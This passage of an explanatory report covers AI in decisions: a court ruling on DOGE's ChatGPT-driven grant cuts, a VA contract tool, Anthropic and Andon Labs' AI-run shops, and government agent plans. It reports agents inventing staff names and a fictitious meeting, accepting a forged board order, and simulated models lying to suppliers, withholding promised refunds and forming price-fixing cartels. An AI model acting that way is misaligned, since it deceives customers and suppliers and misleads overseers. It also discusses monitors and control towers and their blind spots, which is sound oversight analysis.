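McMahon decided the case without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. She ruled that DOGE had no legal power over the grants. Congress gave the NEH's chair the authority to award them, and its rules for dealing with a failed project depend on the chair's findings about the recipient. No statute gave DOGE a part in this, and Trump's orders gave it only an advisory role. McDonald testified that he had made the final decisions, but McMahon relied on his email of 1 April and on his inability to explain why some grants had survived.

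She also ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may choose its own message, but the NEH pays private scholars to say what they think, and DOGE withdrew their money because it disliked their viewpoints and because the grants dated from Biden's presidency. Finally, she ruled that the cancellations violated the guarantee of equal protection that courts find in the Fifth Amendment, because DOGE had treated race, religion, sex and other protected traits as reasons to cancel. When asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, Fox answered that it was "focused on a singular race".

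The government's lawyers argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step", implying that they informed his decisions but did not make them. A chatbot's output can be one piece of evidence among several if an official checks each answer against the file and rejects the bad ones, but neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason.

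McMahon also held that when the government adopts a model's classifications in an official action, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt and decided what to look for. Checking each classification would have removed some absurd results, such as the Roman laws, but an official who correctly identified every project with a disfavoured viewpoint would still have violated the First Amendment.

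Most of the ruling does not depend on AI. McMahon had temporarily blocked the cancellations in July 2025, before she knew about ChatGPT, because she thought the free-speech claim was likely to succeed. The finding that DOGE lacked authority depends on who made the decisions, and would be the same if Fox had read every application himself. Fox's keyword list, which included "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of colour) and "homosexual", also sorted grants by protected traits without a language model. ChatGPT mainly contributed a written record to the equal-protection case. McMahon found hundreds of entries in which the stated reason showed that a grant was labelled only because of its connection to a particular race, sex or other protected trait.

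The ruling establishes, in one district court, that an agency cannot blame a chatbot for an unconstitutional classification. It does not forbid agencies from sorting records with chatbots or set a required level of accuracy. The plaintiffs also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which American courts usually apply when judging whether an agency had good reasons for its actions. McMahon did not decide that claim, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it. The ruling leaves open whether an agency may rely on an undefined, untested prompt for an otherwise lawful purpose.

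The use of ChatGPT became known only because of the lawsuits. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. In December 2025, McMahon ordered the government to complete the record, and it produced about 3,700 more documents, including some that described the keyword searches and the prompts.

The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but not to pay out the grants immediately. Rescinding the letters does not undo all their effects. Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow at the University of Chicago, lost a research fellowship that depended on $30,000 from the NEH, and other scholars said the NEH had required them to take leave from their jobs to do the work it then stopped funding.

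It was unclear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). An appeal could challenge McMahon's power to hear the case. The government had argued that disputes over cancelled grants are contract claims that belong in a specialised court, and two Supreme Court emergency orders from 2025 give that argument some support. McMahon distinguished this case from those orders because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and asked her to set aside the cancellations, not to order payment.

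### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

DOGE had also used language models at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans. Trump's February order had given the department 30 days to review all its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, quickly built a tool to find contracts the department could do without. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the tool's code and prompts and reported on them in June 2025.

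The tool gave text from the contracts to a language model. According to the extract in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, Lavingia told the model to describe who each contract was with, what it provided and who benefited, and to label as "munchable" the contracts that the department could cancel. It was to choose anything that was not "directly supporting patient care", with exceptions for electronic medical records and other computer systems that did support care directly.

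Unlike Fox's prompt, this one had a criterion, but applying it required knowledge of how a hospital works. The tool marked a contract for internet service for cancellation, although the department needs the internet. ProPublica blamed unclear and conflicting instructions, in an article quoted by beSpacific's *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts*. An official who knew the department would have asked what would stop working without the service, though one could defend the label on a literal reading, since an internet connection does not treat anyone.

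The tool also made factual errors. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000, according to ProPublica's report as republished by Truthout. Such a mistake is much easier to catch than a bad judgement about patient care, because anyone who sorted the results by value would have seen the same figure repeated and could have checked it against the department's purchasing records.

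Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". He said he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that others decided what to cancel. But many people inside the department said the process was so opaque that they could not see who made the final decisions. If so, a contractor or doctor who spotted a mistake would not have known whom to tell.

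The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the department had cancelled about 600 by the time GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported on it. If all 600 came from the tool's list, about 70% of the flagged contracts were still in place, so the tool's label was less decisive than a "yes" at the NEH. Reviewers may have rejected many of the tool's suggestions, or they may just not have reached them yet. Some of the cancelled contracts clearly mattered to patients or research, including those for gene-sequencing devices used in developing cancer treatments and for tools to measure and improve nursing care.

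ProPublica reported in a follow-up that Lavingia admitted there had been mistakes and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". He also published the full prompt, which let outside experts examine its faults. ProPublica also reported that two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their consequences for veterans.

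## Language-model agents that run a shop

In the grant cancellations, a chatbot labelled records and people acted on the labels. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, gave a model much more freedom in early 2025, when it let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose what to sell, set the prices and decided who got a discount. Anthropic worked on the project with Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems.

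### The first shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month under the nickname Claudius. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. Under its written instructions, the model owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The published excerpt of the instructions contains no minimum profit margin or rule about discounts.

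The model could search the web for products, change prices in the checkout system and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The staff also acted as the wholesaler, although nobody told the model this.

The shop's full history would not have fitted in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. So the model kept notes to look up later, such as the current balance and the expected cash flow. It tracked stock well enough to reorder when something ran low, and customers told it about delays and other problems.

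The model made little use of this information when it set prices. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind.

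### How customers changed the discount policy

Employees asked for discounts on Slack, and the model gave them numerous discount codes. It then lowered the prices it had quoted to many other people because of those codes. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube, a heavy novelty item. One employee had requested a cube as a joke, and others then wanted one too. The model quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss.

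One employee asked why the shop offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. On those figures, customers would pay about 75% of the list price on average, so the shop would have to mark everything up by a third just to recover its costs. The model replied that this was an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

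The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply when the model bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

### Why a conversation can change the rule

An invented example shows how this differs from ordinary pricing software. A shop buys bottles at $1.50 each, and its sales records suggest that at a price of p dollars it will sell 100 − 40p bottles a week. A program picks the price that maximises

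(p − 1.50) × (100 − 40p)

The profit-maximising price is $2.00, at which the shop sells 20 bottles and makes a profit of $10 a week. A customer who thinks he deserves 25% off cannot tell the program, because its formula contains only costs and sales. If enough customers stopped buying at $2.00, the sales estimate would change and the price might fall, but the program would still be maximising profit.

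A language model receives its goal, its notes, the sales figures and the customer's request all as text, and its reply depends on all of them. Nothing guarantees that the goal will outweigh the request. If the model grants a request for 25% off a $2.00 item, the price drops to $1.50 and the profit disappears. In the shop at Anthropic, each item's price was a number in the checkout system, but the discount policy was largely text in instructions, notes and messages, so customers could change it by adding text of their own.

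Numerical software can also go wrong because of the data people give it, as Aave's price-cap agent did with an exchange rate more than a year old. But borrowers could not have made that agent give more weight to their interests by arguing with it.

Greece's border system updated its estimates with each day's test results, but running the shop did not change the model itself. Claude could apply an earlier lesson only if it had written the lesson down and read it at the right moment. This limit may explain why the discounts came back, though Anthropic did not establish the cause. The company suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests, and reports that learning and memory were substantial problems.

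An agent's notes can also be false. At the end of March 2025 the model began claiming to be a real person, and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Its notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

### Happy Hour

Andon Labs installed similar machines in the offices of several AI and related companies, seven in all by August 2025. The machines used six different language models and sold more than $14,000 worth of goods. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) finds that none made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly intervened. A common mistake was to give discounts after being explicitly told not to.

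In the most extreme case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price, and another customer bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. A customer had earlier asked the agent to include scores for trust and business in every message, and Andon Labs thought it was far more focused on raising these scores than on making a profit.

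Then someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and later cancelled the orders. The company has found that reminding an agent of its profit goal effectively offsets the influence of customers' requests. People talking to an agent can therefore correct its policies as well as damage them, but only if someone notices the problem and raises it.

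The most effective safeguard was outside the conversation, where a person still had to complete each purchase. This check prevented the purchase of a Cybertruck. It also stopped a fraud in which people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second report published that December, describes a more successful business with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely stopped. Anthropic had made several changes:

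| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 | Better business overall, with no separate figure |
| Customer records, and stock records that always showed what each item had cost | Meant to reduce sales at a loss, with no separate figure |
| A required check of price and delivery time before any quote | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
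| A separate agent for custom clothing and gifts | Many of its products made a decent profit |
| A "chief executive" agent to supervise the shopkeeper | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |

Anthropic considers the required check one of the most effective changes. When a customer requested a new product, the model had to look up the cost and delivery time before replying, instead of quoting the first low price it produced. The check worked by giving the model these facts before it answered. It was an instruction in the model's prompt, so it was less binding than a limit built into the checkout.

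The report can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the system and did not test the changes one at a time. The customers, who were Anthropic staff, had also begun to tire of pressing the model for deals, which would have reduced discounts whatever the software did.

People also kept control of payments. The model could browse suppliers' websites, but Anthropic gave it no means of paying, so that it had to check with a person before buying anything.

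### One agent supervising another

The supervising agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, set targets for the shopkeeper and received its reports. In one message, Seymour Cash required its own approval for all financial decisions and banned any price with a margin under 50%. A cube that cost $50 would therefore have to sell for at least $100. In the same message, it said the shop was $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 revenue target, although the sales figure it gave leaves a shortfall of $12,350.80.

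The supervisor rejected more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. The savings from fewer discounts were also at least partly offset by more refunds and store credit, which Anthropic notes gave up the revenue entirely. For example, a shop that gives 50 discounts of $1 and five refunds of $10 each week loses $100. If it cut discounts by 80% and tripled refunds, it would give ten discounts and 15 refunds, and lose $160. Anthropic does not publish the amounts, so the real total may have risen or fallen. It suspects that the business became profitable in spite of the supervisor.

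Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. They sometimes sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Another employee had to tell them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

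Persuasion could also affect who held the supervisor's role of chief executive. During a vote on the supervisor's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. The shopkeeper believed the claim, then mistook the vote on a name for an election of the chief executive and announced that a member of staff had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to reverse the appointment.

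Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the newsroom's agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. By the newspaper's account, the staff also forged a document in which the company's board suspended the chief executive agent's powers. The agent accepted it, and everything in the machine became free.

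A supervisor that reads the same messages as the shopkeeper is exposed to the same stories. A checkout program that rejected any price below cost would not be, though it would also need to cover refunds and credit. Andon Labs uses other language models as monitors. Their main limitation, according to its safety report, is that they see only a short stretch of messages at a time, so they often cannot tell whether an agent's statement is true. When an employee asked in one test who made sure that prices were fair, an agent described a pricing team in which at least two members reviewed every change, and invented names for four people.

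### A shop open to the public

On 10 April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop on Union Street in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave the agent $100,000 and told it to make a profit. The goods carry no price labels, and customers have no price list to check the agent's answers against. A customer picks up a phone and asks the agent, which quotes $28 for a printed mug or $10 for a bar of soap.

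Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the agent also designed the brand, set the opening hours and hired the staff. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a human "Board" when it gets stuck.

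One of the policies the agent wrote covered attendance. An employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. The agent, Luna, sent warnings and arranged extra training, but for months it did not act on the policy. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post in which Andon Labs said the staff handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory". Andon Labs then told the agent to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. The agent recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

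The rule lapsed because the agent did not look up the text that contained it, not because anyone talked the agent out of it. It took effect again when someone told the agent to look. Barmann suspects that the question also led the agent towards dismissal. That is quite possible, since an employer who asks whether a habitually late worker is still a good fit has more or less suggested the answer. It is therefore hard to tell who really made the decision.

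Some of the changes the agent made after conversations were improvements. For example, it had scheduled too few staff for busy weekends and changed this after discussing it with the team, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Ordinary pricing or scheduling software could not have responded to an objection that nobody had entered as data.

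Soon after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the agent had forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The shop is in a good location for passing trade, but the rent would also challenge a human manager, and there is no comparable human-managed shop. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as though he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

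Andon Labs has had similar trouble with an agent at a café in Stockholm. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

### Better results in simulation

Newer models do much better in Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business. Each model runs the business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached about $11,182 from a starting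 balance of $500, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make roughly $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best of these results is about 18% of that estimate.

The agents' faults have changed along with their scores. The first shopkeeper gave away too much, while later models made money in ways that would get a real shop into legal trouble. When a simulated customer asked for a refund on an expired chocolate bar, Opus 4.6 promised one and then withheld it because "every dollar matters". Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another simulation.

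This is probably due in part to the simulation's prompts, which have included instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance. The trend is also not uniform. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and made less money, although it still joined some cartels.

A version called Vending-Bench Arena puts several models in competition and lets them email one another. In July 2026, three models were each buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Conversation again changed a pricing policy, but this time the conversation was between rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Some reports,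 including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), conflate this contest with the solo test in which Opus 5 made $11,182.

### Early models and playful customers

One could attribute much of this to early models and to customers who were playing games. Anthropic's employees tried to make the model misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and some asked for items that few shop customers would request, such as tungsten cubes. Andon Labs accepts that putting its machines in technology companies makes the trials somewhat less realistic. Better models, records and procedures also made the second phase more profitable, which supports Anthropic's early view that many of the failures could be fixed.

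But ordinary customers also want discounts, and some would try fraud if it worked. The agents in the newsroom test still gave everything away, even though most of the improvements had been made by then. At Andon Market, pranks didn't cause the agent to forget the attendance policy, and its model was three versions newer than the first shopkeeper's. The simulations suggest that the latest models are much less generous, but the simulated customers don't include colleagues with months to find a weakness. Andon Market was still using Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, so its losses are a poor guide to how Opus 5 would run a real shop.

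In September 2026, Andon Labs announced that it would open Pion, the platform behind its own businesses, to other organisations. Pion gives agents access to email, phone, banking and a web browser so that they can run a company. It is a research preview with a waiting list, and Andon Labs hopes it will allow many more real-world experiments than Andon Labs could run itself.

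## Government plans for agents in the Emirates, Canada, Australia and Virginia

Andon Labs' agents mostly lost their owner's money. A government's agents could cause other people to lose a permit or a pension, so their exact powers matter. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to move half of its federal government to agentic AI within two years. Canada and Australia have published guidance for officials who want to use agents, and the American state of Virginia has used AI to review its regulations.

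### The Emirates' two-year plan

In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced a target for half of government sectors and services to use agentic AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He called AI an "executive partner" that would support decisions, evaluate results and "introduce improvements in real time". Introducing improvements is the most far-reaching of these roles, because software that set a new threshold for auditing tax returns, for example, would be adjusting a policy.

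In May the Cabinet approved a framework for carrying out the plan (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). Every ministry and federal body forms a team under its minister or head to convert services and operations to agentic systems, set targets and choose the indicators for judging the results. The Cabinet also approved a first list of services to convert and a programme to train 80,000 employees.

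A full strategy followed on 25 November, together with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that FedAI has a single secure gateway and lets federal bodies share what they build, which should reduce costs. But if several ministries use the same agent, a fault in it affects all of them.

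Luukas Ilves, Estonia's former chief information officer, and his colleagues make the general case for such plans in *The Agentic State* (2025), arguing that agents would let governments organise work around results instead of fixed procedures. A citizen could describe what she needs without finding the right office and form, and officials could see the effects of a rule sooner and revise it more often. Ilves spoke at the UAE government's retreat on agentic AI in May. The argument is strongest where a government can measure the result it wants and notice mistakes quickly. Google's cooling system met both conditions, but a government may learn that it wrongly refused a benefit only if the claimant appeals.

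### What the first four agents do

The government launched its first four agents at the same retreat. The table follows the official account in Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026).

| Agent | What it is meant to do | Can it take a binding step? |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Support purchasing teams and speed up their work | No such power described |
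| Tax audit | Improve data checks and tax reviews | Unclear |
| Customer service | Find information quickly for service staff | No such power described; it helps the staff who reply |
| Technical support | Manage IT services and help technicians fix faults | Possibly, on computer systems |

None of these descriptions gives an agent the power to award a contract, assess tax, refuse an application or change a standing rule. The tax agent is the hardest to classify. Suppose it ranked tax returns by risk and officials audited the top 500. The officials would decide what each taxpayer owed, but the agent would largely decide which taxpayers they audited. If it also moved the cut-off from week to week, it would be changing a policy, as version C of the benefits example did. The official description doesn't mention a power to select taxpayers for audit or to change the cut-off.

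The first agents are therefore much closer to decision support than the April announcement suggested. The wording of the target has also become more cautious, changing from "autonomous" models in April to "models supported by Agentic AI" by November. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) has "assistive AI" where WAM has "Agentic AI", but this may only be a difference in translation from Arabic.

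The official announcements of May and November contain no performance data for the four agents, such as error rates, processing times or numbers of complaints. The figures from the retreat came from ADNOC, the state oil company, which reported that use of agentic AI had reached 80% over 90 days. That measures how much employees use the tools, not how well the tools work.

The November strategy does set performance targets. The government wants to cut the time needed for operations and developing strategies by at least half, and to improve the "quality and accuracy" of its output by 90%. The second target needs a definition. An office that gets 95% of its cases right cannot raise its accuracy by 90%, because the result would exceed 100%. It could cut its errors by 90%, from 5% of cases to 0.5%, but WAM does not say whether the government means this.

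### What "half" counts

The April target covered sectors, services and operations. In June, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the project, spoke of "operations, procedures and services", according to Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026). Neither version makes clear whether a large service counts for more than a small one.

A ministry might have ten services that handle a million cases a year, 900,000 of them passport renewals. Converting only passport renewals would cover 10% of its services but 90% of its cases. Converting five of the small services would reach the 50% target but cover perhaps 5% of its cases.

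The phrase "supported by" adds to the uncertainty, because it covers both an agent that summarises an application for an official and one that approves the application itself. The government could therefore reach its target by automating hundreds of thousands of decisions, or without letting an agent make any binding decisions. Ministers have some incentive to count generously, since the prime minister said he would assess them partly on how quickly they adopt the technology, and their own teams choose the indicators.

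Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, explained the 50% figure at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai in October. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services* reports that officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70% had "some sort of tolerance" for AI. The government was not considering the other 30%, because the risk of a mistake was higher than it would accept. To convert half of all services, it would have to convert about 71% of the eligible ones (50 out of 70). The 70% doesn't measure how many services could run without an official, because "some sort of tolerance" could mean anything from letting AI draft a letter to letting it decide a case.

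Al Olama also described a "red line" that bars agents from making any decision that could affect someone's livelihood. He gave passport renewal as an example of a low-risk task, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). The rule is harder to apply to work permits, because a worker may lose her job if the government wrongly refuses to renew one. From March 2027, the government plans to offer everyone who uses its services an AI assistant called Mira, which will at first focus on work permits, passports, health care and education, The National reports.

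Agents could keep to the red line by approving simple renewals and passing every proposed refusal to an official. Whether a case went to an official would then depend on its proposed outcome, not the kind of service. This would not protect someone whose permit expired while her application waited for an official. The official announcements do not describe such a rule for Mira, so it is unclear whether Mira will only take applications or also help to decide them.

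### Scale, opacity and the burden of proof

In *Beware of Government by AI*, former officials Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh call the plan announced in April "reckless". Ramos oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister for digital transformation. They quote a version of the announcement in which AI "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time".

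Their first objection is that an agent's mistake can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, while a caseworker's mistake harms one. They cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a self-learning system wrongly flagged about 35,000 families for fraud, partly because it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. They also cite Robodebt and algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho that cut some disabled people's home care by 20–50%.

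They also argue that agents are opaque. An agent decides in a sequence of steps, each depending on the last, so by the time the harm is visible, its cause may be impossible to trace. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, even the creators of the Arkansas system could not fully explain it.

Finally, they object that automated systems reverse the burden of proof. The state should have to justify stopping a benefit, but in the Dutch and Australian cases people had to prove they owed nothing. This was hardest for those with little time, money or legal help. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker refused residency because the system cannot read his employer's filings.

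The examples support the objection about scale well, but they are not agents that plan and act for themselves. Robodebt, for instance, applied a fixed rule. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh recommend software that augments human decisions instead, which is close to the official description of the first four agents. Their criticism fits the plan the government announced in April better than the agents it launched in May.

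Al Olama's remarks in October bear on the objections in their essay, though he was not replying to it. Keeping agents away from livelihoods and from the riskiest 30% of services would limit the damage from a mistake at scale, if the government applies both rules strictly. His answer to opacity is a central log of what agents do. Reports of the session contain no clear answer on the burden of proof.

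Gulf News and WAM also disagree about who accepted responsibility for mistakes. Gulf News quotes Al Olama as saying that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible if the agent harms a citizen. WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) attributes nearly the same words to Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's digital minister, who was on the same panel, so it would be unwise to treat the statement as a commitment by the Emirates. Even if Al Olama did say it, the migrant worker would still have to prove that his papers were in order.

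### What a control tower can see

Al Olama calls the central log an "agent control tower". Every federal agent has to connect to it, and it records each action and the "thought" behind it. Other agents and people audit the agents continuously. He gave no figures for how many agents are connected or how many problems the audits have found.

A log of this kind can partly address the objection about opacity. In the case of the migrant worker whose employer's filings the software cannot read, the log might show that the agent opened the employer's file at 9.14, found no valid contract and marked the application as incomplete a minute later. An auditor could find the step where the application failed and search for other applications that failed the same way.

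The log might not show that the agent was wrong. If the contract was in the file as a poor scan that the agent could not read, the agent would truthfully record that it had found no contract. Someone would have to open the file to discover the mistake, and an auditing agent that also could not read the scan would miss it. The worker would recognise the mistake at once, but only if he could see the reason for the refusal.

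The recorded "thoughts" need similar caution. If the agent is a language model, they are presumably text it writes before it acts. This text can help an auditor find a misunderstanding, but it may leave out things that influenced the result, so it is weaker evidence than a record of which files the agent opened and what it changed.

The readers Al Olama described all work for, or belong to, the government. He also chairs the new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which guides the government's AI strategy and ensures that federal bodies comply with its standards, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create 'faster and smarter' government* (2026). The authority reports directly to the Cabinet, which set the 50% target. The minister is therefore responsible for both promoting AI and enforcing the rules on its use.

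WAM, Gulf News and Khaleej Times don't mention any right for applicants, courts or outside researchers to see the log. In the American grants case, the public learned about ChatGPT's role because a court ordered the government to hand over its records. Without similar disclosure, people outside the Emirati government have to trust its account of what the control tower finds.

### Approval in Canada, supervision in Australia

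Canada starts with conditions for using agents rather than a target for adopting them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, tells departments to consider agents only if they have defined the intended outcome, the limits on decisions and who is accountable, and can test and manage the risks.

The guide uses the task of arranging a meeting to explain four levels of autonomy:

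| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Assistive | Suggests times; a person chooses one and sends the invitations |
| Semi-autonomous | Proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval |
| High autonomy | Schedules the meeting on a general instruction, logs its actions and tells the user |
| Adaptive autonomy | Watches for changes and proposes or makes new arrangements within set limits |

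For government work, the guide mostly recommends narrow internal tasks in which officials make the final decisions. An agent might check whether applications are complete, fetch the relevant files, and flag information or recommend an outcome. It would pass doubtful cases to an official for full review.

The guide allows agents to act alone in some cases. A person should first confirm any action that changes something, such as sending a message, spending money or updating a record, unless the effect is demonstrably small and "trivially reversible". Version C of the benefits example would fail this test because the office could not recall the review notices it had sent. An official would have to approve each Monday's change.

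Two principles apply specifically to agents. "Bounded autonomy" means tight limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions. "Recoverability" means staff can pause the agent and return the system to a safe state. The agent cannot alter the log of its actions, and the switch that stops it is outside the agent.

The guide illustrates these principles with an invented agent that drafts replies to the public. The agent is not allowed to close cases, but some replies cause the ticketing system to mark a case as resolved automatically. During a rush of enquiries, the agent begins to trigger closures this way. In the well-designed version, the agent pauses automatically and staff reopen the affected cases. As in Aave's failure, limiting one action is not enough if a permitted action has the same effect through another part of the system.

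The guide also warns of "automation drift", in which officials under pressure begin to treat an agent's recommendations as decisions. Officials treated ChatGPT's answers about humanities grants in roughly this way, although they had shown little interest in checking them from the start. The guide's remedies include spot checks, and having experts occasionally do the agent's work by hand and compare the results.

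Australia's guidance gives agents more freedom to act than Canada's. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, announced in June 2026, suggests a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, in which agents run by themselves while people watch and step in when necessary. For most actions that change something, Canada prefers a "human-in-the-loop" arrangement, in which the agent waits for approval.

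A hypothetical office illustrates the trade-off between approving every case and checking a sample. Its agent handles 2,000 cases a day and gets 1% of them, or 20, wrong. If officials spend three minutes approving each case, the work takes 100 hours a day, or about 13 full-time staff. Careful officials might catch most of the 20 mistakes before they took effect. If one official instead checks a random 5% of cases after the agent has acted, the work takes five hours a day, but she finds only one mistake a day on average. She could notice a pattern over several weeks and stop the agent, but by then several hundred people would have received wrong decisions.

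Australia's addendum emphasises monitoring and reversal. It recommends auditable logs, "kill switches" to halt agents quickly, and rollback to the last known safe state. Staff with the right authority can watch an agent in real time, adjust its actions, or pause or stop it, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026).

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* states in its monitoring chapter that Australian agencies "must" monitor their agents continuously and "should" establish a control tower to oversee the whole system. The tower may track errors, security, costs and compliance, and may recommend or automate responses to incidents. Its users are the agency's business staff, system owners and governance teams. Like the Emirati version, it is for internal supervision, so someone who wanted to challenge a decision would need another way to get the records.

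The Canadian and Australian documents are guidance, and neither contains evidence that departments follow it or that it works. Binding law also governs some automated decisions, and the Canadian guide tells departments to check whether Canada's directive on automated decision-making applies.

### Virginia's review of its regulations

Virginia's project comes closest to having AI change rules, because its software reviews the rules themselves. In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin issued Executive Order 51, which launched what his office called the first "agentic" AI review of regulations in the United States. The tool scans the state's regulations and guidance documents for provisions that conflict with the law, duplicate one another or could be shorter.

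Despite its name, the Virginia project is decision support, because the tool identifies possible changes to regulations but does not make them. A state agency has to decide whether a suggestion is right and then amend the text through the state's ordinary rule-making procedure, which usually includes public notice and a chance to comment.

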